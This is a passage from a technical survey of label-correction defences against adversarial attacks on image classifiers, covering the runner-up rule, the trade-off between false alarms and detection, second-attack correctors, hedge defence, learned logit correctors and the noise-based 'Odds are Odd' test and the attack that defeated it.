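Against the attack that favoured it, the rule corrected 182 of the 762 images that the defence got wrong, or about 24%. The rule never applied to any of the 762 that had other wrong labels, and there may have been some. This is still better than returning the runner-up did against FGSM in the memo, despite the large budget. Reducing the pixel values to two bits and using more robust networks may have weakened the attack enough to keep the true class near the top.

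Sharma and colleagues point out that the improvement was possible only because the defence was designed with perfect knowledge of the attack, which was their own entry. The defence would have needed a different rule against an attack that favoured "manhole cover".

### Two ranks that are easy to confuse

The runner-up rule works when the original class was correct and ranks second after the attack, whatever the wrong class's rank was before it. *FDA* calls the original class's rank after the attack the "old label's new rank", and the wrong class's rank before it the "new label's old rank". Much of the published evidence on rankings concerns the new label's old rank.

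*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examined 115,695 PGD and C&W images that also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. In 59.8% of cases, the other network had ranked the wrong class in its top three for the original image, and in 70.5% it had ranked it in its top five. This shows that attacks often confuse similar classes, but it does not give the true class's rank after the attack.

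The same applies to the 66% to 73% that *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks* reports for DeepFool, which is how often the wrong class had ranked second on the original image. Those figures may also come from few images. For ResNet-50, all four percentages given for ranks 2 to 5 are whole multiples of 1/38, which would be unlikely in a large sample.

### What the Places365 results allow

In that study, Li and colleagues also report top-1 and top-5 accuracy after each attack. The difference between the two is the share of images whose true class ranked second to fifth. The runner-up rule returns only the second-ranked class, so it cannot be correct more often than this.

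The tests covered DeepFool and three versions of FGSM on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using scene photographs from the Places365 dataset. One version was untargeted, one aimed at a random class and one aimed at the class with the lowest predicted probability.

Their own method is a lookup table that maps each wrong class to a likely original class. To build it, they split 36,500 images into two halves and attacked the first. For each wrong class, they took the images that were given that label after the attack and averaged the probabilities the network had assigned to them before it. The class with the highest average became the table's answer. If most of the images that ended up as "beach" had started as "coast", the table would return "coast" for every attacked image labelled "beach", regardless of the other scores, including the runner-up's.

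Averaging the probabilities worked better than counting how often each original class led to each wrong one. For untargeted FGSM on ResNet-50, the true class was among the table's top five answers for 32.82% of images with averaging and 25.32% with counting. Averaging gives less weight to images that the network was unsure about, which it often misclassified even before the attack.

The results for ResNet-50 on the second half of the images were:

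| Attack | True class first | True class in ranks 2 to 5 | Lookup returns true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 42.5% | 40.1% | 13.2% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 16.7% | 47.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM, random target | 0.1% | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| FGSM, least likely target | 0.01% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The other two networks gave similar results. The true class ranked second to fifth for 41% to 43% of DeepFool images, 38% to 42% of untargeted FGSM images, 7% to 8% of images made with a random target and less than 1% of those made with the least likely target.

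The true class was still first for 42.5% of DeepFool images, partly because ResNet-50 had misclassified about 45.75% of the clean photographs. DeepFool moves an image away from the class the network first gave it, so when that class was wrong, the attack could land on the right one by accident. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepFool would have had to land on the true class for 93% of the misclassified images, and the true class had not been in the original top five for about a third of them. The attack probably failed to change some correct labels.

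If a defender returned the runner-up for every DeepFool image on ResNet-50, at most 40.1% of the answers would be right, compared with 42.5% if the defender did nothing. The swap could help on AlexNet, where up to 41% of answers could be right instead of 33%, and on ResNet-18, where up to 43% could be right instead of 37%. Mopuri et al. saw near-perfect swaps, but they started only from correctly classified images, so these numbers do not contradict their results. A recovery rate should count only successful attacks on such images, and the Places365 results do not report those separately.

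The limits for targeted attacks are much more informative. Very few images had the true class first, so nearly all the attacks had succeeded, and the rule could have recovered at most 9.2% of them with a random target and 0.7% with the least likely one. The lookup table recovered 5.1% with the least likely target, more than the rule could have. Pictures of the same scene tend to share a least likely class, so the wrong label gives some information about the original one even when the true class has dropped out of the top five. The lookup did hardly better than guessing with a random target, which gives no such information.

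The lookup can do much better with fewer classes. On MNIST, it found the true class for 39.8% of untargeted FGSM images, compared with about 11% for a random guess among the other nine digits. However, the defender needs images from the same attack to build the table, whereas the runner-up rule needs no preparation.

Li and colleagues also made untargeted FGSM on AlexNet continue until the wrong class reached a set probability. The lookup found the network's original class 15.8% of the time without this requirement, 10.3% when the probability had to reach 0.6, and 8.3% when it had to reach 0.9. They did not test returning the runner-up in this experiment, but it would probably do worse too, because a more confident wrong answer generally means the image is further past the decision boundary.

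### Expected results by type of attack

In the table below, "measured" means that an experiment recorded the runner-up's success or the true class's rank after the attack. "Limit" means that the measured ranks give only an upper limit on the rule's success. The inferred entries are based on how close each attack's images should be to the boundary. For HopSkipJump and LocalSearch, that expectation comes from the analysis by Morimoto and colleagues.

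| Attack | Expected result for the runner-up rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| C&W, ordinary settings | good: 96.4% on ResNet-18, 71.6% on VGG-11 | measured, Gupte and colleagues |
| C&W, high κ | poor | inferred |
| C&W, targeted | usually poor | measured without a rate, Brama and colleagues |
| DeepFool | probably good on images first classified correctly | measured, but in conflict: almost always second in Mopuri and colleagues, 6.6% to 8.8% in Gupte and colleagues |
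| Boundary Attack | often good | measured without a rate, Brama and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | good | inferred |
| LocalSearch | worse than HopSkipJump | inferred |
| PGD | poor: 0.6% to 10.2% | measured, Gupte and colleagues |
| FGSM, full step | poor on ImageNet: 1.0% to 6.4% | measured, Gupte and colleagues |
| FGSM, smallest step that works | often good | measured without a rate, Brama and colleagues |
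| FGSM, random target | at most about 9% | limit, Places365 |
| FGSM, least likely target | at most about 1% | limit, Places365 |
| Adversarial transformation network | corrects about 24% of errors, if the defender knows the label it favours | measured, Sharma and colleagues |

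## What does the swap cost on ordinary images?

Recovery rates are measured only on adversarial images. A trigger also fires on some clean images, where the swap usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Most systems presumably receive far more clean images than adversarial ones, so even a low false alarm rate can cancel the benefit.

### The break-even point

Let p be the share of incoming images that are adversarial and fool the network. The detector flags a share d of these, and the runner-up is right for a share r of the flagged ones. The network's answer was wrong for all of them, so the swap gains p × d × r correct answers per incoming image.

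The other 1 − p of the images are clean, and the detector wrongly flags a share f of them. Among these false alarms, let a be the share whose top class is right and s the share whose runner-up is right. The swap gives up the first group and gains the second, so it loses (1 − p) × f × (a − s). Images that the detector does not flag keep their labels either way. Swapping therefore beats doing nothing when

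p × d × r > (1 − p) × f × (a − s)

and the two sides are equal when

p / (1 − p) = f × (a − s) / (d × r)

Suppose d = 0.95, r = 0.9, f = 0.05, a = 0.95 and s = 0.04. The right-hand side is then 0.0455 / 0.855, or about 0.053, so the swap breaks even at p ≈ 5%. If 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial, the swap corrects about 86 of them and makes about 450 answers on clean images wrong. If 1,000 are adversarial, it corrects 855 and makes about 410 answers on clean images wrong.

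The break-even point depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate f | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 17.6% |

The two columns are close because a − s and d × r are both near 0.9, so they almost cancel out. With a detector and a recovery rate this good, the swap helps overall only if adversarial images are at least about as common as false alarms would be on clean traffic. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports errors on 461 of 21,673 clean images, or 2.13%, which would put the break-even point at about 2.2%.

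The swap does much worse when the recovery rate is low. Gupte and colleagues found that the runner-up was correct for about 10% of PGD images at their smaller budget. With r = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, about a third of all images would have to be adversarial for the swap to break even. Always swapping means setting d and f to 1, and about half of all images would then have to be adversarial, even with r = 0.9.

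A suspect list containing one of 1,000 equally common classes flags only about 0.1% of clean images. The "Jigsaw puzzle" rule from the 2018 competition corrected 18.2% of the images from the attack it was built for, so its corrections would offset its false alarms if about 0.5% of images came from that attack.

The defender cannot assume a particular value of p, because attackers decide how many images to send and may also trigger false alarms on purpose.

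### Which clean images set off the alarm

We can't assume that *a* equals the network's overall accuracy, because false alarms are not a random sample of clean images. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) presents Argos, a detector that redraws parts of a picture to fit the predicted label and checks whether the results are consistent with the original. A wrong label can cause a mismatch even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, Argos detected misclassified clean images with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.97 for adversarial ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random target image above a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.

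Argos missed a tanker truck that the network had labelled an airplane, because the metal tank looked enough like a wing for the redrawn versions to be consistent. It did catch an airplane labelled a ship.

Detectors that flag images near the decision boundary should also flag many misclassified ones, because the margin there is small. Suppose that only the top two classes are plausible and that the network's probabilities are accurate. For images with margin m, the top class is right with probability 1 / (1 + e^−m) and the runner-up is right the rest of the time, so

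a − s = (1 − e^−m) / (1 + e^−m)

| Margin | Top class right | Runner-up right | a − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.99 |

At a margin of 0.1, applying the swap to 100 clean images would lose about five correct answers on average. Real networks are often overconfident, so the top class may be right less often than its predicted probability indicates.

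Low confidence is a useful but far from reliable sign of an error. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) used the top class's probability to separate a ResNet-18's right answers from its wrong ones on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The average AUROC was 0.79, ranging from 0.71 for noise to 0.83 for weather effects.

The best evidence on s comes from a defence against model copying. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) alters the probabilities that a classifier returns so that a copy trained on them is worse. Its main method never changes the top class. A variant applies a minimum alteration to the probabilities for every image, which changes the top class for some images with very small margins. Many of these images were already misclassified, and for those the true class was the runner-up 68% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100.

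Some of the flips therefore corrected errors. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by only about half the share of predictions that flipped, so a − s was about 0.5. This is not quite a test of the runner-up rule, because the alteration can also promote a class ranked below the runner-up.

The share of such images depends on the network. Ullah and Khojasteh found margins below 1 for 2.4% of images on CIFAR-10, 13.4% on CIFAR-100 and 9.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

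If each image has only one correct label, s equals (1 − a) times the share of misclassified images whose runner-up label is correct. The example above used a = 0.95 and s = 0.04, which implies a share of 80%. Using 68% or 33% instead barely changes the break-even point, because only 5% of the false alarms were misclassified before the swap.

It matters more if the detector is more likely to flag images that the network misclassifies. Suppose the network is right on 95% of clean images, and the detector flags 4% of those and 24% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but a falls to 0.76. If the runner-up is right for 68% of the misclassified images, s rises to 0.16 and the break-even point drops from 5% to 3.4%. If the runner-up is right for 33% of them, the break-even point is 3.8%.

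Some ImageNet photographs have several acceptable labels, so the swap can replace one correct label with another. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that networks' second predictions were still significantly less accurate than their first when it counted every acceptable label as correct.

Changing the answer can help even when there are no attacks. With p = 0, it helps if s > a, that is, if the replacement is right more often than the flagged answer. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) achieved this with two small models that take only the network's probabilities as input. The first predicts whether the answer is wrong, and the second predicts whether the error is a serious one, such as confusing a benign lesion with a malignant one. If both predict yes, the system returns the most probable class from the opposite category,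 which may not be the runner-up. Otherwise it keeps the original answer, partly because the network's second guess might be worse.

Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.5% on photographs of skin lesions, from 76.9% to 77.6% on cat and dog breeds, and from 68.4% to 69.2% on prostate tissue. Depending on the dataset, about half to two-thirds of the answers the first model flagged were wrong. A detector of adversarial images would rarely be that selective on ordinary images, since most of its false alarms would probably flag correct answers.

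### Swapping or refusing

So far every error has counted the same, which can be misleading. On the lesion images, the system cut the number of benign lesions labelled malignant from 153 to 75, but the number of malignant lesions labelled benign rose from 67 to 70. Accuracy improved even though the system missed three more cancers. In a doubtful case, a doctor might prefer that the system give no label.

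Refusing to answer avoids both kinds of error but has a cost of its own. Let an error cost 1 and a refusal cost c, and let q be the share of flagged images that are adversarial:

q = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

For a flagged image, the top class is right with probability (1 − q) × a and the runner-up with probability q × r + (1 − q) × s. Refusing is the cheapest choice when c is less than the error rate of the better of the two answers. With the values from the first example:

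| p | Flagged images that are adversarial | Top class right | Runner-up right | Refuse if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 80% | 18% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 50% | 47.5% | 47% | 0.525 |
| 20% | 83% | 17% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 86% | 0.14 |

The case for refusing is strongest near the break-even point, where the top label and the runner-up are each wrong more than half the time. Even when nearly every flagged image is adversarial, the runner-up is wrong in 10% of cases, so refusing is still better if a refusal is less than a tenth as bad as an error.

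Morimoto and colleagues describe a case in which refusing to classify an image is harmful. A self-driving car detects an attack on a road sign. If the car ignores the sign, it may drive past a stop sign. If it always stops, it may stop at what is really a speed-limit sign. In that setting, a refusal could do as much harm as an error.

Published accuracy figures for detectors often include refused adversarial images as successes. By that measure, Argos raised average accuracy on attacked images from 14.0% to 81.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A system that used the same detector but swapped each flagged image's label for the runner-up would score on those images only when the runner-up was right, so its accuracy could be much lower.

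### A detector and a corrector in one pipeline

Morimoto and colleagues combined their corrector, which attacks a picture again until its label changes, with an existing detector called A2D and tested the complete system.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, designed A2D around the observation that adversarial examples are usually easier to attack than clean images. They first estimated the smallest perturbation that would change each image's label. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.385 for clean images and 0.0005 for C&W images, but 0.274 for FGSM images, which are therefore much harder to tell apart from clean ones. The estimate took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so A2D counts attack steps instead:

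1. Attack 1,000 clean images and record how many steps it takes to change each label.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these counts, after transforming them if they do not roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Attack each incoming image in the same way, count the steps n and compute z = (n − μ) / σ.
4. Flag the image if z is below −1.28, a threshold that flags 10% of the original clean images.

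The attack has to be iterative, since FGSM always takes one step and so gives every image the same count. Zhao and colleagues used BIM, an L2 version of BIM, Boundary Attack, and JSMA, which repeatedly changes the pixels that most affect the chosen class. Another version of A2D compares an image's step count with the counts for known clean and adversarial images instead of using a threshold.

Clean images take more computing time than adversarial ones because they are harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, the BIM detector queried the network 65 times on average for a clean image and 14 times for an adversarial one. With Boundary Attack, the averages were 744 for clean images and 252 for adversarial ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the number of steps and treating any image that reaches the cap as clean.

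A2D looks like a good match for the runner-up rule because it flags images near a decision boundary, but Morimoto and colleagues did not test the two together. The table below shows their CIFAR-10 results for the DeepFool version of their corrector, averaged over FGSM, BIM, JSMA and C&W images. The last column applies the break-even formula.

| Attack used in the detector | Adversarial images detected | Clean images passed | Adversarial images given the right label | Break-even p |
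|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 94.0% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 13.1% |
| BIM, L2 version | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 13.9% |
| JSMA | 95.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% | 13.7% |
| Boundary Attack | 77.5% | 96.4% | 74.5% | 4.6% |

In any triggered defence, the detection rate caps the share of adversarial images that get the right label. With Boundary Attack, the corrector fixed about 96% of the images it received, but the detector missed 22.5% of the adversarial images. A perfect corrector would have raised the share labelled correctly only from 74.5% to 77.5%.

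Accuracy on clean images equalled the pass rate in every case, so every false alarm became an error. The test evidently used only clean images that the network had classified correctly, so a = 1 and s = 0. Returning the runner-up would have reduced accuracy by exactly the same amount on these images. In ordinary use, some of the flagged images would already have the wrong label, so either method should reduce accuracy somewhat less.

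The threshold was meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the actual rates ranged from 3.6% to 17.3% across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the detector based on Boundary Attack missed the most attacks but would often be the best choice. It gave the right label to 15.9 percentage points fewer adversarial images than the JSMA detector, but to 10.7 points more clean ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher unless more than about 40% of images are adversarial. Against FGSM alone, where it detected only 52.4% of the adversarial images, that threshold is about 30%.

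## Do more elaborate correction methods pick the label better?

More elaborate methods probably don't pick the label better for images near the decision boundary, where the true class is usually already the runner-up. Farther from the boundary, some methods recover many images that the runner-up rule would miss, though mostly when the attacker has not prepared for the correction. Both conclusions come from comparing separate experiments, because none of the experiments below included the runner-up rule as a baseline.

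### Attacking the picture a second time

The corrector that Morimoto and colleagues paired with A2D dates from January 2026. It treats every picture it receives as adversarial, so it rejects the current label and returns whatever label the second attack produces. The method needs no training and no information about the original attack. Morimoto et al. tried three ways of perturbing the picture:

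- FGSM: compute the gradient once, then move along it in increments of 0.001 until the label changes.
- BIM: take up to ten steps of 0.05, with a new gradient for each.
- DeepFool: step to the nearest estimated boundary, up to 100 times.

Suppose a minimum-size attack moved a picture by δ and left it just past the boundary between its true class A and a wrong class B. Moving it back by a tiny fraction of δ would restore the label A. The defender does not know δ, but if A and B are the only classes with high scores and the network is roughly linear, changing the picture to lower B's score moves it back towards A.

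If A and B are the only classes with high scores, though, A already has the second-highest score, so the defender could pick it without computing a gradient.

The two methods can pick different labels when a third class is close. Suppose the true class is A and the logits are 5.0 for B, 4.7 for C and 4.6 for A, so the runner-up is C. If a second attack can close the gap to A at a rate of 2 per unit of perturbation and the gap to C at only 0.5, then A's boundary is 0.2 units away and C's is 0.6. The DeepFool version of the second attack would correctly return A. If the true class were C instead, the runner-up would be right and the second attack wrong.

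The FGSM and BIM versions should follow the runner-up more closely. They raise the cross-entropy loss for B, which pushes up every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. With probabilities of 0.50 for B, 0.45 for A and 0.05 for C, the push on A's logit would be nine times the push on C's.

### How close the images were to the boundary

Morimoto and colleagues tested the corrector against seven untargeted attacks on three datasets, with 1,000 images for each combination. The network had classified all the original images correctly, and all the attacks had succeeded. Every version of the corrector recovered more than 90% of the true labels for each combination. The table shows results for the DeepFool version on CIFAR-10, with the average L2 sizes of the original and second attacks.

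| Original attack | True class recovered | Size of original attack | Size of second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.1% | 1.139 | 0.0032 |
| BIM | 99.7% | 0.270 | 0.0005 |
| DeepFool | 99.9% | 0.196 | 0.0030 |
| C&W | 99.8% | 0.157 | 0.0003 |
| JSMA | 99.4% | 0.724 | 0.0041 |
| LocalSearch | 91.3% | 5.756 | 0.0194 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.1% | 0.468 | 0.0006 |

The second attack was never more than about 1.5% of the size of the first, so nearly all these images were almost on the decision boundary. We would expect this from DeepFool, but FGSM and BIM usually use a fixed perturbation budget. Here they evidently stopped about as soon as they succeeded, probably because Morimoto et al. used the default settings of the Foolbox library. If BIM had changed every value by 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10, its perturbations would have had an L2 size of about 1.7 instead of 0.27.

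So all seven were in effect minimum-size attacks, and the runner-up rule should also do well against those. We can't tell from these results how well a second attack would work against PGD or a full-step FGSM.

DeepFool on MNIST was an exception. The second attack had to cover a distance of 0.18 to 0.32, compared with 1.80 for the original, and recovery fell to between 94.4% and 97.8%. Tursynbek and colleagues' results for DeepFool on MNIST suggest that the runner-up rule might well have done better here, although their networks were different.

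The second attack can restore the right class without reversing the first. Morimoto and colleagues compared the second perturbation with the reverse of the first using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the DeepFool version on CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.978 for C&W images but 0.008 for LocalSearch images, most of which still returned to the right class. They suggest that the adversarial region bulges into the true class's region, so many directions lead back to the true class.

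Morimoto and colleagues found similar evidence using random noise. They adapted a text defence, making 25 noisy copies of each image and returning the most common label. If the boundary were flat, the noisy copies would land on either side of it about equally often. With the best noise level for each attack, the vote recovered 97.3% of DeepFool images and 92.1% of C&W images on ImageNet, but only 42.1% of LocalSearch images. The noise level needs tuning. On CIFAR-10, one level recovered 81.8% of C&W images, while a level ten times as high recovered 14.9%.

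Morimoto et al. also compared their corrector, the second attack, with a method by Kao and colleagues that alters or removes the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. On CIFAR-10, Kao and colleagues' method recovered the correct label for 58.1% of FGSM images and 93.6% of C&W images, while the second attack recovered it for at least 99% of both. JPEG compression recovered it for 9.3% and 40.4%. Morimoto et al. took the competing figures from Kao and colleagues' paper, so the test images and network weights differed, but the gap on FGSM is too large for these differences to matter much.

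### Targets further down the ranking

Targeted attacks are a harder test. Morimoto and colleagues aimed each attack at the class that the network had originally ranked second, third, fourth or fifth. The second attack remained untargeted, since the defender doesn't know the true class. These are the recovery rates for the DeepFool version on CIFAR-10:

| Original attack | Target ranked 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
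|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% | 12.2% |
| BIM | 99.4% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 84.7% |
| C&W | 99.7% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 84.5% |
| JSMA | 99.5% | 89.1% | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.2% | 92.0% | 88.2% | 82.8% |

Among the attacks aimed at the fifth-ranked class, FGSM was the hardest to correct on all three datasets, with recovery between 12% and 17%. Guessing at random among the nine other classes on CIFAR-10 would recover 11%. FGSM moves in a straight line set by a single gradient, so it needs a large perturbation to reach an unlikely class. Its average perturbation rose from 1.06 for the second-ranked class to 9.18 for the fifth, whereas C&W's rose only from 0.16 to 0.27.

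Morimoto et al. plotted two of the failures. In one, a third class lay between the wrong class and the true one, and the second attack ended there. In the other, the true class was next to the adversarial image, but the gradient pointed elsewhere. The runner-up rule would probably fail in the first case too, but it might succeed in the second because it doesn't depend on the gradient.

The C&W results are more encouraging for the runner-up rule than the targeted example from Brama and colleagues, in which the true class fell to 11th. If the C&W images in the table were as close to a boundary as the untargeted ones, the class just across it would nearly always be the runner-up. The true class would then have been second for roughly 85% of the images aimed at the fifth-ranked class. This inference covers only fairly likely targets, not much less likely ones such as "snowmobile" for an image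 of a poodle.

### Images that went further past the boundary

In *Properties of adv−1* (2018), Worzyk and Kramer attacked adversarial images a second time. They made 1,000 adversarial images with each of several attacks, then applied every attack to every set. C&W images were easy to restore. With FGSM as the second attack, 99.6% of them returned to their true class on MNIST, 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet.

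Averaged over the second attacks, only 15.5% of BIM images returned to their true class on MNIST, 0.26% on CIFAR-10 and 0.91% on ImageNet. Morimoto and colleagues, however, recovered nearly all their BIM images, so we can't tell much from an attack's name about how hard its images are to correct.

Distance from the boundary probably accounts for much of the difference. Worzyk and Kramer found that adversarial images generally took less perturbation to relabel than clean ones, though BIM was an exception. A2D later used this observation for detection. Worzyk and Kramer's second attacks also kept the settings of the first, whereas Morimoto et al. stopped as soon as the label changed. A second attack that continues after the label changes can pass through the true class into another.

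In *Class Retrieval of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Al-Afandi and Horváth ran a short targeted attack from the adversarial image towards each possible class except the current label, and measured the loss for that class at the end. They took the class with the lowest loss as the correct label. They reasoned that an attacked image still contains most of the features of its true class, so that class should be the easiest to restore.

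This method can in principle recover a true class that has fallen well down the ranking, if its score rises quickly enough. On average it recovered the true class for 53% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet, where guessing would recover about 11% on either dataset. The paper gives two figures for MNIST, 88% and 94%. The attacks were PGD, the momentum iterative method, DeepFool and a patch attack, which can change one area of the image by any amount. For the other three attacks, Al-Afandi and Horváth allowed distortions of up to 0.8 on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10, which are very large if they are on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

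The averages mix attacks that should suit the runner-up rule with attacks that should not, so they can't show which method is better. The more elaborate method clearly takes more computation, because the defender needs one attack for every other class, or 999 on the full ImageNet. Al-Afandi and Horváth therefore used ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes at a time.

### Networks trained on adversarial examples

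None of the networks so far had adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) tested an adversarially trained network. They used PGD to attack the 8,492 CIFAR-10 test images that it had classified correctly, and the attack fooled it on 2,908 of them. They then attacked the wrong predictions, which returned 1,928 of those images (66%) to the right class.

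This is far better than the results for BIM images on ordinary networks. A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the decision boundary harder to reach, so an attack that only just succeeds within its budget cannot go far past the boundary. The runner-up might then also be correct fairly often, but Wu and colleagues did not report how often.

The second attack also changed 2,551 of the 5,584 correct labels that the first had left unchanged. Applying it to every attacked image would have reduced the number of correct answers from 5,584 to 4,961, so, like the runner-up rule, it should be applied only when something triggers it.

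Wu and colleagues' main method, hedge defence, avoids this by attacking all the classes at once. It perturbs the picture to maximise the sum of the cross-entropy losses for every class:

−(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_C)

Here p_k is the probability of class k and C is the number of classes. The sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so maximising it pushes the picture away from uncertain predictions. Wu et al. argue that adversarial training makes the true class's score change more slowly around a picture than a wrong class's score does, so an attack on all the classes should damage the wrong class more. Their analysis of a simple linear model shows that the method makes things worse if the true class has the steeper slope.

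They applied 20 steps to every picture, clean or attacked. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network they tested, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, rose from 66.16% to 72.66%. Random noise raised it to only 67.76%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.10% to 90.62%. The gain was smaller, from 66.15% to 68.61%, when they counted an image as wrong if any of nine attacks fooled the network.

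Hedge defence left an ordinary network's accuracy at 0% under PGD. Under DeepFool, it raised accuracy from 0.83% to 74.71%, but random noise raised it to 74.57%. In these tests, the more complicated method gave a defender with an ordinary network almost no benefit over noise.

Wu and colleagues also attacked one defended network with knowledge of the defence. Accuracy fell from 66.38% to 65.78%, still above the 63.17% without hedge defence. Their attack left out a part of the gradient that takes a lot of computation, so a better attack might lower accuracy further.

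### Learning to correct the logits

The logits may contain information beyond their order. In 2019, Li and colleagues tried to use this information by training a correcting network that passes all 1,000 ImageNet logits through a layer of 10,000 hidden units.

They attacked the whole ImageNet training set, recorded the logits before and after, and trained the corrector to produce the true label from either set of logits. 30% of the training examples were clean, so that the corrector would learn to leave the network's answers on clean images unchanged. It therefore needs no separate detector. The table gives its accuracy for ResNet-50 on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, with a separate corrector for each attack.

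| Attack | Attacked images corrected | Clean images still correct |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 96.5% |
| Momentum iterative method | 87.8% | 96.3% |
| DeepFool | 76.1% | 97.0% |
| C&W | 66.8% | 82.8% |

A learned corrector looks most useful against PGD. In Gupte and colleagues' test on ResNet-18, the runner-up label was correct for only 0.6% of PGD images at a similar budget. The networks and settings differ, but that could hardly explain a gap of nearly 75 percentage points between the two methods.

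For DeepFool, returning the second-ranked class may work better than the learned corrector. If the true class is almost always second, as Mopuri and colleagues found, this would recover more than 76.1% without any training. The second-ranked class also did better against C&W in Gupte and colleagues' tests, but those tests assumed perfect detection, whereas the learned corrector also had to identify which images to change.

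Against DeepFool, the corrector depends on the true class's logit, but against PGD it depends heavily on a few fixed classes instead, such as "manhole cover". When Li et al. lowered the logits of ten such classes by 20, the correction almost always failed, even when the classes were unrelated to the picture.

This explains why the correctors transfer unevenly between attacks. In the table below, each column is a corrector trained on one attack, and each row is the attack it was tested on.

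| Attack faced | Trained on PGD | Trained on DeepFool | Trained on C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepFool | 54.5% | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| C&W | 10.3% | 19.2% | 66.8% |

A corrector trained on DeepFool relies on the true class having a high score, and after a PGD attack it doesn't. The corrector trained on PGD can still use the fixed classes to correct about half of the DeepFool images.

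One result suggests that the corrector may partly rely on information the attack adds to the image. On DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, the corrector was right on 88.29% of PGD images, although the network itself classified only 74.47% of the clean images correctly. PGD uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Li and colleagues compare this to "label leaking", a similar effect in adversarial training. Attacks that don't use the true label, such as those aimed at a random class, might be harder to correct.

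### Measuring how the scores react to noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) introduced the test that checks which classes gain on the top class when random noise is added to the image. The true class of an adversarial image tends to gain unusually fast.

Some classes gain more than others even on clean images, so the method adjusts for what is normal:

1. For each pair of a top class and a rival, use clean training images to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rival's gain under noise.
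2. For a new picture, average the gain g over many noisy copies and compute (g − μ) / σ for each rival.
3. Subtract a threshold chosen for that pair of classes to keep false alarms rare.
4. If any result is zero or more, flag the picture and return the rival with the highest result.

Suppose the label is dog, with fox 1 logit behind and cat 3 behind. Under noise, fox gains 0.4 and cat gains 1.5. If fox normally gains 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its adjusted gain is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.2 = 1. If cat normally gains 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its adjusted gain is (1.5 − 0.3)/0.3 = 4. Only cat exceeds the threshold of 2 used for both classes, so the method returns cat even though fox is the runner-up.

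A more accurate version replaces the last step with a small classifier for each label, trained on PGD images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 96.2% clean accuracy, PGD reduced accuracy to 2.6%. The correction raised it to 92.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On a smaller network, accuracy after correction was 89.5% for the PGD images used in training and 77.9% for C&W images, which the classifiers had not been trained on.

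The runner-up rule tends to do better on C&W than on PGD, so the two methods seem to rely on different things. Roth and colleagues found that their PGD images were slightly further from the nearest boundary than natural images were, with average distances of 0.37 and 0.27. Adding noise moved the scores towards the true class, but on average not far enough to put it first. Using the classifier's label for a noisy copy would therefore have failed on these images, although it worked well on the minimum-size attacks in Morimoto and colleagues' tests.

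### How attackers defeated the noise test

Roth and colleagues tested their defence against a specially designed attack that averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of each image. Accuracy after correction fell to about 56%. This was still far higher than the accuracy of the undefended networks, but later in 2019 *Are Odds Really Odd?* described a much more effective attack.

The attacker records the average logits of clean images in each class, with and without noise. They then choose a target class and perturb the image until its logits match that class's averages in both conditions. The adversarial image now reacts to noise much as an ordinary image of the target class would, and the true class no longer gains unusually fast when noise is added.

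On CIFAR-10, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a suitable noise level, the test detected 99.9% of ordinary adversarial images but only 2.2% of these. The experiment didn't measure correction, but Roth and colleagues' basic method relabels only the images it flags, so it could have corrected at most 2.2%.

Training a detector on the new images did not solve the problem. One such detector caught 62.7% of them, but an attack that also targeted the detector reduced this to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9% of the images from a fresh attack.

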